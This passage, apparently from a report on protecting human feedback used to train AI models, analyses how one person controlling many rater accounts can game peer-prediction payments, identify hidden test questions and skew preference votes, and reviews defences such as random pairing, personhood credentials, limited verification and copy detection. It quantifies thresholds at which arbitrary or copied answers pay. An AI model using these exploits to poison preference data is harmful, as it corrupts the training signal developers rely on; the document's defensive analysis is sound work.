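The second step estimates how often the two raters would match if neither looked at the replies. If both always choose "left", they match on the shared pair and on the unrelated pairs, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If both toss coins, they earn 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. Honest raters earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

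Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. The result holds even if raters differ in ability and can use a different strategy on each task.

### Agreeing with yourself

Now suppose Ana also controls Ben's account. She needs a rule that gives the same answer from both accounts but varies from pair to pair, such as choosing "left" whenever the prompt begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. She can apply this rule without reading either reply. Her accounts always agree on a shared pair and, if the rule splits the pairs evenly, match on unrelated pairs half the time. Each account therefore earns 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times the honest rate.

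| Ana's strategy | Pay when paired with her other account | Pay when paired with an honest rater |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose "left" | 0 | 0 |
| Give the same arbitrary answer from every account | 0.50 | 0 |
| Judge once and copy the answer to every account | 0.50 | 0.18 |

If a share *s* of her pairings are with herself, arbitrary answers earn 0.50*s* per task, which exceeds the 0.18 from honest answers once *s* is above 36%. If she would need 0.08 per task to make up for the effort of judging carefully, honest answers bring a net gain of only 0.10, and the threshold falls to 20%.

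A platform that buys three judgements per pair can easily exceed this threshold by accident. Suppose two of the three accounts belong to Ana, and the platform compares each account with one of the others at random. Each of Ana's accounts is then compared with her other account half the time, and earns 0.25. The third rater, the only one who did the work, earns nothing because Ana's answers are unrelated to the truth.

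The threshold depends on how often honest raters agree. If each is right with probability *p*, honest pay is (2*p* − 1)² / 2 and the threshold is (2*p* − 1)².

| Accuracy of honest raters | How often they agree | Honest pay | Self-pairing needed for arbitrary answers to pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.02 | over 4% |
| 70% | 58% | 0.08 | over 16% |
| 80% | 68% | 0.18 | over 36% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.32 | over 64% |

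At the InstructGPT labellers' agreement rate of about 73%, the threshold would be 46%. Close calls and matters of taste are much easier to exploit, and these are the questions on which a developer most needs human opinions. Questions where one answer is far more common than the other are also vulnerable. If 90% of the items in a safety task are harmless, raters with 80% accuracy earn about 0.065, and the threshold falls to 13%. When raters compare two replies, the developer can avoid this imbalance by randomising which reply appears on the left.

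Copying a real judgement is better still for Ana, because it has no threshold. If the same pair reaches ten of her accounts, she can read the replies once and submit the same answer from each account. Even if the platform never compares two of her accounts, they earn 10 × 0.18 = 1.8 points for one judgement. An honest rater would have to judge ten pairs to earn as much.

An attacker with multiple accounts might not need to read the replies. If she uses an AI model that picks the better reply 75% of the time, she earns 0.15 when its answers are compared with those of honest raters, and 0.50 when they are compared with the same answers submitted from her other accounts.

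### The assumption that fails

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't collude because they don't know who else is judging their tasks. This assumption fails for Ana, who opened the other account judging her tasks.

*Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) assumes that raters' private judgements are statistically independent once the correct answer is fixed, so one rater's judgement reveals nothing more about another's, and describes this as standard in the field. Its theorems also require each rater to turn that judgement into a report independently of the other raters. Under these assumptions, two honest raters with 80% accuracy are both wrong about the same pair 4% of the time, but if Ana is equally accurate and copies her judgement to a second account, both of her accounts are wrong 20% of the time.

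Her arbitrary rule breaks the assumption about reports because both accounts follow it and it has nothing to do with the replies. With copying, the second account adds no independent judgement. In both cases the formula treats the extra agreement as a sign of careful work. The same mistake inflates reliability weights learned from agreement.

### Comparisons that share an answer

The Dasgupta–Ghosh formula treats tasks as interchangeable, but comparisons are often linked. If A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses these links to set payments for comparison data, including the kind used to train language models.

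Suppose Ana says that A beats B. The platform finds one rater who compared a third option, C, with B and another who compared C with A. If Ana is right, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. She therefore earns two points if C beat B but lost to A, loses two if C lost to B but beat A, and otherwise gets nothing. If she had chosen B, the gains and losses would be swapped.

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payment on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of the people earned a positive amount with their real preferences, compared with about half when random answers replaced everyone's preferences. The method assumes that raters have broadly similar tastes, and the authors warn that it may fail on polarised subjects such as politics.

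They proved that the honest equilibrium pays at least as well as any other in which everybody uses the same strategy. Equilibria with different strategies might pay more, but they considered these unlikely because of the complex coordination required. One person with three accounts can coordinate them easily. Ana can invent a ranking, such as A first, C second and B third, and use it to answer every comparison.

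If all three comparisons come from Ana's accounts, her accounts earn an average of 0.67 points each. Honest raters who are 80% accurate on every comparison earn 0.24. Ana's threshold is again 36% of the comparisons that determine her pay. Her accounts also never judge the same pair, so a platform that looks only for repeated pairs would miss them.

### Later mechanisms

Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues introduced in 2016, extends the Dasgupta–Ghosh method to questions with more than two possible answers. It treats two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance, so "good" might match "very good". With two balanced options, it pays the same as the Dasgupta–Ghosh method, so the 36% threshold still applies.

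A mechanism based on determinants gives a stronger guarantee. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, makes honesty a rater's best strategy whatever strategies the others use, provided that raters act independently and treat all their tasks alike. The platform divides the shared tasks into two batches and, for each batch, makes a table of how often each combination of answers occurred. With two options, the determinant of this table is

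$$(\text{both left}) \times (\text{both right}) - (\text{left, right}) \times (\text{right, left})$$

It is zero on average if the two raters' answers are unrelated. A rater's pay is the product of the two batches' determinants.

For honest raters with 80% accuracy, the expected shares give a determinant of 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09, and multiplying two such determinants gives 0.0081. For two accounts that always agree, the determinant is 0.5² = 0.25, and the product is 0.0625. Arbitrary answers therefore pay more than honest ones once 13% of Ana's pairings are between her own accounts. Multiplying the determinants increases the relative reward for strong agreement, which helps someone whose accounts always agree.

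### When the theory allows for cheats

Jurca and Faltings studied the case where customers review the same service and one person controls many of the accounts. They found that deterring this person costs more than deterring the same number of colluders with one account each, because a single owner can let some accounts lose money so that others gain more.

No payment rule can help if one person submits every report. But one honest report is provably enough in principle, even if the attacker controls all the others. The payments must be set so that the attacker's accounts together earn what a single forecast of the honest report would earn. Additional accounts then refine that forecast instead of each earning a separate payment. In simulations, the platform's costs grew exponentially once the attacker held more than half of the reports.

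The platform must also know how many accounts the attacker has and how often good and bad services satisfy their customers. More importantly, the proof assumes that each account has its own experience to report. In the paper's running example, 80% of plumbers are good, and customers are satisfied with 90% of good plumbers' work and 15% of bad plumbers' work. Suppose someone who controls five of the six reviews hires a plumber once and is satisfied.

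After her one visit, she thinks there is an 87% chance that the sixth customer was satisfied too. The formula treats five positive reviews as a 90% forecast, and three positive and two negative reviews as an 84% forecast. With logarithmic scoring, the mixed reviews pay slightly more, so a formula meant to make her honest gives her a reason to post two false complaints.

In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be to profit from lying under a version of the 2005 mechanism. In their example, 100 raters label an item "high" or "low", and two thirds of honest labels are "high". An honest rater earns 0.627 on average. If 27 raters agree always to say "high", each earns 0.625, slightly less than an honest rater, but if 28 do so, each earns 0.629, slightly more.

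The figure of 28 applies to a group whose members agree on a plan in advance but then each see only their own judgement, so one person with several accounts may not need that many. If one person judges the item once and submits the answer from two accounts, each account already earns 0.629. Han, Tao and colleagues note that honesty stops being stable even for small groups if the members can share what they have seen.

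In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) assume that a single adversary controls a fraction α of the accounts, sees everything those accounts see, and reports whatever it likes. This describes one person with many accounts, but their aim is to keep honesty worthwhile for everybody else.

Their simple mechanism guarantees that an ordinary rater can gain no more than about 4α by lying. In the balanced example, honest raters are paid 0.18, so when α is 5%, the possible gain of 0.20 is larger than the whole honest payment. A more robust mechanism shrinks the possible gain towards zero as the number of tasks grows, but the proof requires α to be below 1/900. If one person controls ten accounts, the proof therefore applies only when the pool has more than 9,000. Neither mechanism prevents the adversary from collecting money, and their paper leaves detecting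 and punishing such accounts to future work.

### Keeping one person's accounts apart

Random pairing is a good defence against arbitrary answers when the pool is large. If Ana controls 10 of 1,000 accounts, only 0.9% of her pairings are with another of her own accounts, and arbitrary answers earn her less than 0.005 points per task.

Randomly pairing raters doesn't stop copying by itself, because copying earns money even when every comparison is with an honest rater. To prevent it, the platform must also randomly choose who judges each pair of responses. With three judgements per pair, a pair sent to one of Ana's accounts then has about a 1.8% chance of also reaching another of them. If raters choose their own work from a list, she can have all ten accounts judge the same pairs.

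Randomness helps much less in specialist work. A project in a less common language might have 30 accounts. If ten are Ana's, a response pair sent to one of them has a 53% chance of also reaching another of hers. If 12 are hers, each of her accounts is matched with another of her own 38% of the time, and arbitrary answers pay her more than honest ones.

The platform can also avoid giving the same pair to accounts that might be linked, for example because they share a payment address or joined on the same day. If two honest raters look linked, they receive different pairs and neither loses any work, so the platform can act on clues that would be far too weak to justify a ban. The rule also has to cover related comparisons if the platform uses a payment like Chen, Feng and Yu's. It can't separate accounts that show no sign of a common owner.

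### Hidden test questions

A platform can avoid relying on agreement by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows, but only if some questions have clear answers. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang note that such questions are laborious to write, that the platform has to pay raters to answer them, and that they don't apply to matters of opinion. Dasgupta and Ghosh considered it very wasteful to use enough of them to motivate careful work.

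Extra accounts weaken the tests partly by giving a guesser more attempts. Suppose each account must get at least eight of ten easy two-choice tests right. A careful rater who is right 95% of the time has a 99% chance of passing, while someone who guesses has a 5.5% chance. With 20 accounts, the guesser can expect about one to pass.

The other problem is that someone with several accounts can identify the tests by noticing which questions repeat. Suppose the platform has a bank of 100 tests, shows ten to each account, and sends every ordinary pair to only one account. Someone with ten accounts will on average see 26 tests on more than one of them, and will know they are tests because ordinary pairs never repeat. The person can then answer those carefully and click through the rest, or share the list with other workers. The platform can hide the tests by repeating ordinary pairs too, but it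 then has to buy more judgements. Writing new tests for every account would also work, but would cost much more.

Some systems use tests as an entry requirement. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which AI models rank each other's answers and gain influence and rewards partly by agreeing with the consensus. New participants must first complete test requests, and the company behind the network argues that the computing power this takes makes multiple identities unprofitable. The tests do add an expense for each identity, but they measure ability, so one capable model could pass them under ten names and then agree with itself in every ranking.

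### Pairing with verified raters

The platform could compare unknown accounts only with trusted raters, whose identity and care it has checked. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that even a small chance of a trusted rater on each task makes careful honesty essentially the only equilibrium, and the platform needn't know which rater is trusted. But this result also assumes that raters act independently. If the rest of Ana's pairings are with her own accounts, at least 64% of all her pairings must be with trusted raters to keep arbitrary answers from paying more than honest ones.

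One verified rater can serve as the comparison for several accounts. With three judgements per pair, the platform could have a verified rater supply one and pay the other two accounts for agreeing with it. Arbitrary answers would then earn nothing, but a third of the judgements would have to come from verified people. The platform would also have to decide whom to trust, which Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang regard as a weakness of the whole approach.

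Copying still pays even then. If both unverified accounts belong to Ana, she can judge the pair once, submit the same answer from both, and earn 0.18 from each. The leave-one-out rule for datasets would pay nothing for exact copies, but it would also cut the pay of honest raters who agree.

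## Can feedback be limited to one account per person?

Feedback can be only partly limited to one account per person. Identity documents and body scans make it hard for one person to enrol twice, but they don't stop that person from renting accounts that other people opened. Cryptographers have designed a credential that would let a rating site count each person once without learning who they are, though by late 2026 only a small fraction of the world's population held one. An operator who wants to settle a single vote may not need to check everybody. If 95 accounts favour one model and five favour another, it is enough to confirm that six of the 95 belong to different people, because the other model has at most five supporters.

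### Phone numbers and identity documents

An email or phone check shows that someone can open a mailbox or receive a text message, but it does not rule out a second mailbox or number. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such identifiers are not scarce enough to tell people apart. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites Meta's estimate that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false ones.

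An operator can also limit the number of accounts from one internet address, but many people may share an address, so the limit has to be high. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a more unusual idea, a test that a person can pass easily once but not twice. Early versions were memory tests designed so that remembering the first attempt would confuse anyone who tried again. In trials with volunteers, these tests were far too unreliable to use.

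A government document with a live selfie is a much stronger check. The document connects the account to a legal identity, and the selfie connects the document to the person in front of the camera. But Adler and colleagues point out that software can generate a realistic picture of a person holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports. Some passports and national identity cards contain a chip with digitally signed data, which is far harder to fake than a photo of a card, but many American identity cards have no such chip.

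Even a genuine document shows only who opened the account, and the trade in labelling accounts suggests that somebody else may do the work.

A check that some people evade can still protect a vote if both sides evade it equally. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* treats each voter's number of accounts as random, with probabilities that depend on the check. Suppose 600 people prefer A and 400 prefer B, and the check lets one person in ten hold three accounts and everyone else one. The expected count is 720 to 480, and A almost certainly wins. But if B's supporters are better organised and average more than 1.8 accounts each, while A's still average 1.2, B will probably win.

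### Scanning the body

A biometric uniqueness check compares a newcomer's face, fingerprints or irises with those of everyone already enrolled. World ID, the largest system of this kind, scans irises with a device called the Orb. If the scan matches nobody in the database, the newcomer receives a credential. World's published method protects the iris data by splitting it into fragments that separate computers hold and compare.

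Such a system can wrongly reject an honest newcomer who resembles somebody else, and this becomes more likely as the database grows. If each comparison had a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, the newcomer would have a 1.8% chance of rejection with 18 million people in the database and a 63% chance with a billion. These figures are illustrative, not World's error rates.

The system can also miss a returning person. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on a database of faces. People who deliberately changed their appearance got past the check in 1.8% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 40 times would have about a 52% chance of getting a second credential. The operator therefore has to limit attempts, but must do so before it knows who is in front of the camera. The result doesn't apply directly to irises, which are harder to disguise.

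An attacker may not need a disguise if the enrolment software has flaws. If someone starts two enrolments at once, both scans count as new because neither is in the database yet, and the person receives two credentials. Wang and colleagues reproduced this failure in a model of an earlier research system. An attacker might also submit a genuine scan for comparison but store a blank record in its place, so that the next scan finds no match. The design by Wang and colleagues ties the comparison, the stored record and the credential to a single scan, and cancels an enrolment if the database has changed since the comparison.

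### Vouching and meeting in person

In other systems, existing members vouch for newcomers. A vouch is good evidence that a person exists but weaker evidence that they have no other account. Someone could get colleagues to vouch for one account and cousins to vouch for another.

Software can look for extra accounts in the pattern of friendships. Suppose Ana opens 20 extra accounts on a social network and links them to one another and to her real account. Other people will mostly refuse friend requests from accounts they don't recognise. If they all do, every chain of friends from an extra account to the rest of the network passes through Ana's real account. SybilGuard and later systems use this kind of bottleneck to limit how many accounts an attacker can add.

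In the version Conitzer and Yokoo describe, the operator starts with some accounts it already trusts. It then rejects every account that would lose all connection to the trusted ones if a single other account disappeared. Two friends can defeat this rule by linking the same fake accounts to both of their real ones, so an operator who expects up to *k* people to conspire must test what happens when any *k* accounts are removed. The operator must also repeat the test after each round of rejections, because a rejected account may have been keeping another one connected.

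If *k* is 2, an honest newcomer with only two friends on the network is likely to fail. The method also needs a record of friendships, which a voting site or labelling platform usually doesn't have and would be slow to build. A reviewer of BrightID, an app that verifies people through their social connections, complains of trouble finding people to connect with (Ide and Sharma, *Personhood Credentials*, 2025). The vouching network behind the Ğ1 currency had 2,590 members in April 2020, according to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025).

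In-person events can limit people to one credential each because nobody can be in two places at once. If every event takes place at the same hour and each attendee gets one credential, nobody can collect two. The organisers don't need to know anyone's name, but everyone has to attend, and attend again if the credentials expire.

Idena moved the idea online by having all its members solve puzzles at the same time. This is safe only if each person can solve just one set of puzzles in the time allowed. A program that can solve them could take the test under many names. According to Porcelli, people also rented out their keys to "puppeteers" who controlled many identities.

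### Counting people without naming them

Documents, scans and vouching all leave somebody with a record of who enrolled. If every rating site kept such a record, each could connect a person's name to their opinions. Adler and colleagues propose a *personhood credential*, which separates the check on the person from the use of the account. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder can then use it at many sites under unconnected pseudonyms. It works as follows:

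1. Mei applies to an issuer, such as a tax office. The issuer checks that she is a real person and has not enrolled before. It can mark her tax number as used without recording which credential she received.
2. Mei's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones.
3. When Mei joins a rating site, her phone proves that it holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the list. It does this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site doesn't learn which key is hers.
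4. The phone also combines the secret key with the site's name to produce a number, known as a *nullifier*:

$$\text{nullifier} = H(\text{secret key},\ \text{site name})$$

5. The site looks for this number in its records. If it is new, Mei gets an account. If it is already there, she has an account and can't open another.

H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Mei's phone produces the same number every time she visits this site and an unrelated number at any other site. Two sites that compare their records can't tell that they share a user, even if the issuer helps them.

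A site that bans Mei can keep her number and refuse her if she comes back. This would remove much of the reason to distrust newcomers, since a rater could no longer abandon a bad record by opening a new account. The site could also allow each person three accounts, for example, as long as it can count each person's accounts.

Because of the privacy protection, developers who combine data from several sites may count the same person more than once. If Mei rates the same models on three sites, she appears once in each site's data but three times in the combined dataset. As Porcelli points out, nobody can correct such a total without linking the sites, which the design prevents.

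### What exists in late 2026

Porcelli reports that World had verified about 18 million people by its own count, up from the 6 million sign-ups it announced in July 2024. Eighteen million is about one person in 450 worldwide. In October 2026 World made its World ID app available in more than 150 countries, but getting the "Proof of Human" credential still requires visiting an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

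World has been looking for more places where people can use the credential. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the money will help expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that the company also launched tools for banks and AI agents in October. These announcements show where World hopes to find customers, but they don't establish how many people use the credential there.

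The European Union is taking a different route by requiring every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds official identity data. Each person's set of data must be unique within the state, so the wallet could in principle support one account per person. But Porcelli notes two obstacles. If someone shows the data to several sites in the ordinary way, the sites can tell it is the same person. And a site must register before it can ask a wallet for the data, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026.

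Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check a person's wallet and give them a limited number of digital tokens. The issuer signs these without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later. The person's browser spends one token at each site, and the site learns only that a real person is visiting. Each person could appear on a site as at most *k* visitors until the tokens expire. This limit won't be secure until wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym at the issuer.

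Unlike Mei's credential, the tokens do not let a site recognise a returning visitor. If tokens lasted a day and *k* were 1, one person could vote as what look like 30 different visitors in a month. A ranking that collects votes for months would need either long-lasting tokens or a nullifier for each site. Porcelli describes the nullifier as the better solution but not yet ready to deploy.

The sites where people rate AI models still range from Outlier, which requires an identity document, to compar:IA, which doesn't require an account. A mandatory check with the European wallet would end the open access that has helped compar:IA collect votes, although the wallet might otherwise suit a site run by the French government.

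### Renting, replacing and inventing credentials

Even with a perfect uniqueness check, an attacker can pay other people for their credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the guarantees of systems such as World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials. In the earlier example of an attack worth $10,000, the attacker could offer 150 people up to $67 each to open an account on the voting site and hand over the login. Because the nullifier is different for every site, each person would give up only their one account on that site and could still use their credential everywhere else. Losing that account may not matter to someone who never rates AI models.

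The rent would probably be much more than the few cents a phone check costs, and recruiting 150 people is riskier than buying 150 phone verifications. But paying people this way would be vote buying, which is a form of collusion, not a false-name attack.

Issuers can require holders to prove regularly that they still control their credentials, or make the credentials expire. This limits the damage from theft, but someone who is renting out a credential can come back and pass the check. Replacing lost credentials is another weak point. If a replacement has a new secret key, it produces new nullifiers, so a banned rater could claim to have lost their phone and return as a newcomer. If the issuer tries to prevent this by making replacement difficult, honest people who lose a phone will be locked out for longer.

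Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who takes part online. But if a site accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to open three accounts. By Douceur's formula, a ranking that tolerates 10% hostile accounts would then tolerate only about 3.3% hostile people. The site can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different populations, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with one another whether somebody has already used it.

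A dishonest issuer could invent people by adding public keys to its list, and proofs from those keys would look the same as anyone else's. An auditor might notice if the list were longer than the eligible population, but 150 false keys among 18 million would not stand out. The issuer's interests therefore matter. Sam Altman, for example, co-founded both OpenAI and Tools for Humanity, the company that led the development of World ID. This would be a potential conflict of interest if a ranking that included OpenAI's models relied on World ID, though it is not evidence of abuse.

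### A verified person may not be the judge

A personhood credential shows that somebody enrolled, but it can't show who or what chose between two answers. Porcelli's design deliberately lets people send a program to a site in their place, within their own limit. World is also developing checks for AI agents that act for a verified person. Delegation makes sense for booking a table, but a developer collecting preferences usually wants to know what the person thinks.

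Suppose 100 verified people rate a pair of answers, and 30 of them let the same AI assistant choose. If the assistant makes the same choice each time, the developer has at most 71 separate judgements, and the assistant controls 30% of the vote. Even a perfect credential system would count 100 different people, because nobody has opened an extra account.

Some of the people Ide and Sharma interviewed suggested repeated face or fingerprint checks, or blocking access from unfamiliar places, to stop people from sharing their credentials. On a labelling platform, such checks could make it harder for an account owner in Spain to pass work to someone in Nairobi. But they show only who is at the computer, so the owner can pass a face check and still paste in a chatbot's answer.

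### Who would stop taking part

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep one. Biometrics could reach more people because nearly everyone has a face, irises or fingerprints, but they don't work equally well for everybody. One of Ide and Sharma's interviewees said construction work had worn down their father's fingerprints. Another, on the American west coast, thought it impractical to travel to an Orb.

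Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people in October 2024, mostly in the United States and Europe, and asked how they would like to prove their personhood to different services. For banking, healthcare, government services and employment checks, the most popular choice was a government document. For applications based on language models, a phone number came first and an iris scan second. Participants therefore preferred one of the weakest checks in the setting closest to AI feedback. They trusted governments most to issue credentials, though some accepted private companies for social media and AI applications. One person didn't want a government credential for social media because it might add more surveillance.

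The sample was small, and 87% of the participants had a university degree, so the percentages are a poor guide to the public's views. The reasons people gave are more useful. One woman who earned money from online studies thought that bots or unusually quick participants were taking her places, and that a personhood check might help her. Such a check can protect a paid rater's income, although it can also intrude on their privacy.

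Losing anonymity could be more serious when people rate answers about sensitive subjects such as abortion, mental illness or their own government. If an account is tied to a passport, the operator could connect each judgement to a name, and an authority might demand the records. A personhood credential avoids this connection, but raters have to believe that it does. One interviewee preferred email to an iris scan because she knew what information the email system kept. The credential also can't prevent ordinary browser tracking.

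If the people who refuse a check have different opinions from those who accept it, the check can change a result without catching any cheats. Suppose 600 visitors prefer A and 400 prefer B. If half of A's supporters and 80% of B's complete the check, B wins 320 to 300. Without the check, an attacker would need 201 extra accounts to make B win.

### Checking only some accounts

Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposes checking the identities behind only some accounts. People first vote without identifying themselves. The operator then asks selected accounts for proof of identity, choosing them so that nobody can gain from using more than one account.

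To confirm the result of a majority vote, the operator only needs to verify one more vote for the winner than the loser received in total. It doesn't need to check the loser's votes. Suppose A has 95 votes and B has five. If six of A's accounts prove that they belong to six different people, A has more supporters than B even if all of B's votes are genuine, so the operator doesn't need to check A's other 89 votes.

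| Votes for A and B | Accounts the operator must check |
|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 6 |
| 80 to 20 | 21 |
| 60 to 40 | 41 |
| 51 to 49 | 50 |

Someone with several accounts can prove their identity for only one of them, because using the same documents twice would reveal the duplicate. The operator removes any account that doesn't respond and starts again with the remaining votes. In the earlier example of one A supporter with three accounts against two B supporters, A leads three to two. The operator asks all three A accounts for proof. Their owner can provide it for only one, so the operator removes the other two, and B leads two to one. Both B supporters then prove their identities, and B wins.

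Conitzer and Yokoo give a general condition for deciding which accounts to check. The operator must check at least two accounts in every group that could belong to one person and would have helped that person more than a single account. Anyone who has gained by using extra accounts will then have to leave at least one verification request unanswered.

In a majority vote that A leads by *l*, a person needs at least *l* + 1 accounts to gain from cheating, because with fewer A would have won anyway. The operator can therefore leave up to *l* − 1 of the accounts that voted for A unchecked, since any group of *l* + 1 of them will still include at least two that it has checked. If A leads by 95 to 5, *l* is 90, so the operator can leave 89 of these accounts unchecked and must check the other six.

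The same condition works for the auction in which Alice used two accounts to take a pair of items from Bob. The operator asks both winning accounts for proof. Alice can provide it for only one, and once the operator removes the other, Bob wins.

The method saves little work when a vote is close, which is when a few extra accounts are most likely to matter. It also doesn't prevent Alice from paying a friend to answer for her second account. Honest people who ignore the request lose their votes, though a side with a large lead can lose some votes and still win. If half of A's 95 supporters ignore the operator, the operator will need to send about 12 requests to get six answers. In a close vote, the result may depend on which side's supporters are more willing to identify themselves.

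Because the check comes after the vote, the operator may also learn how a named person voted. It could avoid this by asking for a personhood credential instead of a passport, with a nullifier specific to that vote. Two accounts with the same owner would then produce the same nullifier, but the operator would not learn who the owner was.

Limited verification works for a single decision, such as whether to replace one model with another. It doesn't reduce the work if raters care about the exact Bradley–Terry scores. Any two accounts that voted the same way could then belong to one person, giving that person more influence than a single account would, so the operator must check both. If each side has at least two votes, the operator must check every account.

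## Can accounts run by one person be recognised from their behaviour?

Behaviour can reveal that one person runs several accounts if the accounts share a phone, a bank account or a long run of identical answers. It is much less reliable evidence when the owner varies the answers, and every method also flags some honest people who resemble each other. Such errors are hard to avoid in a large pool, because 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs.

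### Devices, addresses and payments

A platform can record the browser, phone and internet address behind each account. This catches careless people, but not someone who gives each account its own residential proxy.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Sybil-Resistant Truth Discovery Framework for Mobile Crowdsensing*, tried to identify phones by their motion sensors. Tiny manufacturing differences affect what each sensor reports, so in theory every phone has its own fingerprint. In the experiment, phones of the same model gave such similar readings that the software usually grouped them together. It could therefore mistake an honest person's account for an attacker's extra account if both people used the same model of iPhone.

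Payment details are harder to vary, because the money has to reach the attacker. Yuan and colleagues found one real attack on ChinaCrowds, a crowdsourcing platform, and could confirm it because six of the workers had the same bank account. But a couple may also share a bank account, and an attacker can use a relative's. Voting sites that don't pay participants have no payment details to compare.

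### Timing and writing style

Lin and colleagues also compared when accounts did their work. Ten volunteers measured Wi-Fi signals at ten places. Eight had one account each, and two played attackers with five accounts each. An attacker who visited a place once and reported from several accounts left nearly identical trails a short time apart. Comparing these trails worked better than comparing phones or lists of completed tasks. On a labelling platform, the equivalent would be several accounts that judge the same pairs in the same order, each a minute behind the last.

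The same idea works on much larger sites. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which researchers at Duke University and Facebook built to find accounts that act alike at roughly the same time. Such methods usually build a graph that links accounts whose actions match closely, then look for groups within it. On the AI agent registries, Xiong and colleagues saw groups of wallets rate long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels.

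A script can add random delays, however, and honest raters may all start at once when a platform releases new tasks.

Writing style can help identify accounts run by one person if raters write prompts or explain their choices. For example, two accounts may contain the same spelling mistake or use semicolons unusually often. But plain votes contain no writing to compare, and an attacker can use a language model to rewrite each account's text in a different style.

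### Shared mistakes

The platform can also test for copying by checking whether two accounts' answers are more alike than those of independent raters would be. The likelihood test that Huang and colleagues designed for Arena instead examines one account at a time.

Frequent agreement between two accounts is weak evidence that one person runs both, because accurate raters usually agree. Two independent raters who are each right 98% of the time have a 13% chance of giving identical answers to 50 comparisons. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. Over 50 comparisons with known answers, two independent raters with 80% accuracy will both be wrong about 2 times (50 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if one person with that accuracy judges each pair once and submits the answer from two accounts, both accounts will be wrong about 10 times (50 × 0.2).

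Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this into a formula for finding websites that copy from each other. Let ε be the chance that an independent source is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the chance that a copier copies any given answer. Each question then multiplies the odds of copying by one of these factors:

$$\text{both right: } 1 - c + \frac{c}{1-\varepsilon} \qquad \text{same wrong answer: } 1 - c + \frac{cn}{\varepsilon} \qquad \text{different answers: } 1 - c$$

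| Answers from the two accounts | Factor with 100 possible wrong answers | Factor with one possible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 400 | 4.2 |
| Different | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The table uses ε = 0.2 and c = 0.8. Two bookshops that misspell an author's name in the same way have probably copied, because there are many ways to misspell it. A comparison between two responses has only one wrong answer, so one shared mistake is far weaker evidence, and the platform needs many shared mistakes.

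Fifty comparisons are enough to detect complete copying. If two accounts share 40 right answers and ten mistakes, the odds of copying rise about 2.5 billion-fold. If the attacker copies only half the answers and judges the rest afresh for each account, the two accounts will typically share 36 right answers and six mistakes, and differ on eight comparisons. Even with c correctly set to 0.5, the odds of copying then rise only about 200-fold. It would take 200 comparisons to raise them more than a billion-fold.

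Dong and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation where they added false sources to establish a false value against 25 other sources. Even 1,000 false sources failed when they copied everything from one member of the group. About 500 succeeded when they copied 80% of their other answers and picked the rest at random, and six were enough when they copied half. Four were enough when they copied 80% from a source that was always right elsewhere, but falsifying five values at once this way took more than 700.

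On real listings from 877 online bookshops, the method judged 508 pairs of shops likely to be dependent. Allowing for copying and for each shop's accuracy raised the share of correct author lists from 71% to 87% in a sample of 100 books. Discounting copies therefore helps correct the tendency of reliability estimates to reward duplicates. Nobody checked which shops had copied, so it is unknown how many of the 508 judgements were correct.

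### When no answer is wrong

Many preference questions have no right answer, so there are no mistakes to count. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, suggest a more general test. If two sources are independent, the chance of seeing both sets of answers equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second:

$$P(D_1, D_2) = P(D_1) \times P(D_2)$$

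A large departure from this suggests that one source depends on the other. Systematic disagreement is also evidence of dependence, so an attacker can't hide the link between two accounts by making one always contradict the other.

In preference data, shared unpopular choices suggest copying, much as shared mistakes do when questions have correct answers. Suppose 90% of raters prefer response A and 10% prefer B. Two independent raters both choose B 1% of the time, while two copied accounts do so 10% of the time. Copying makes a shared vote for B ten times as likely, but a shared vote for A only about 1.1 times as likely, because independent raters already both choose A 81% of the time.

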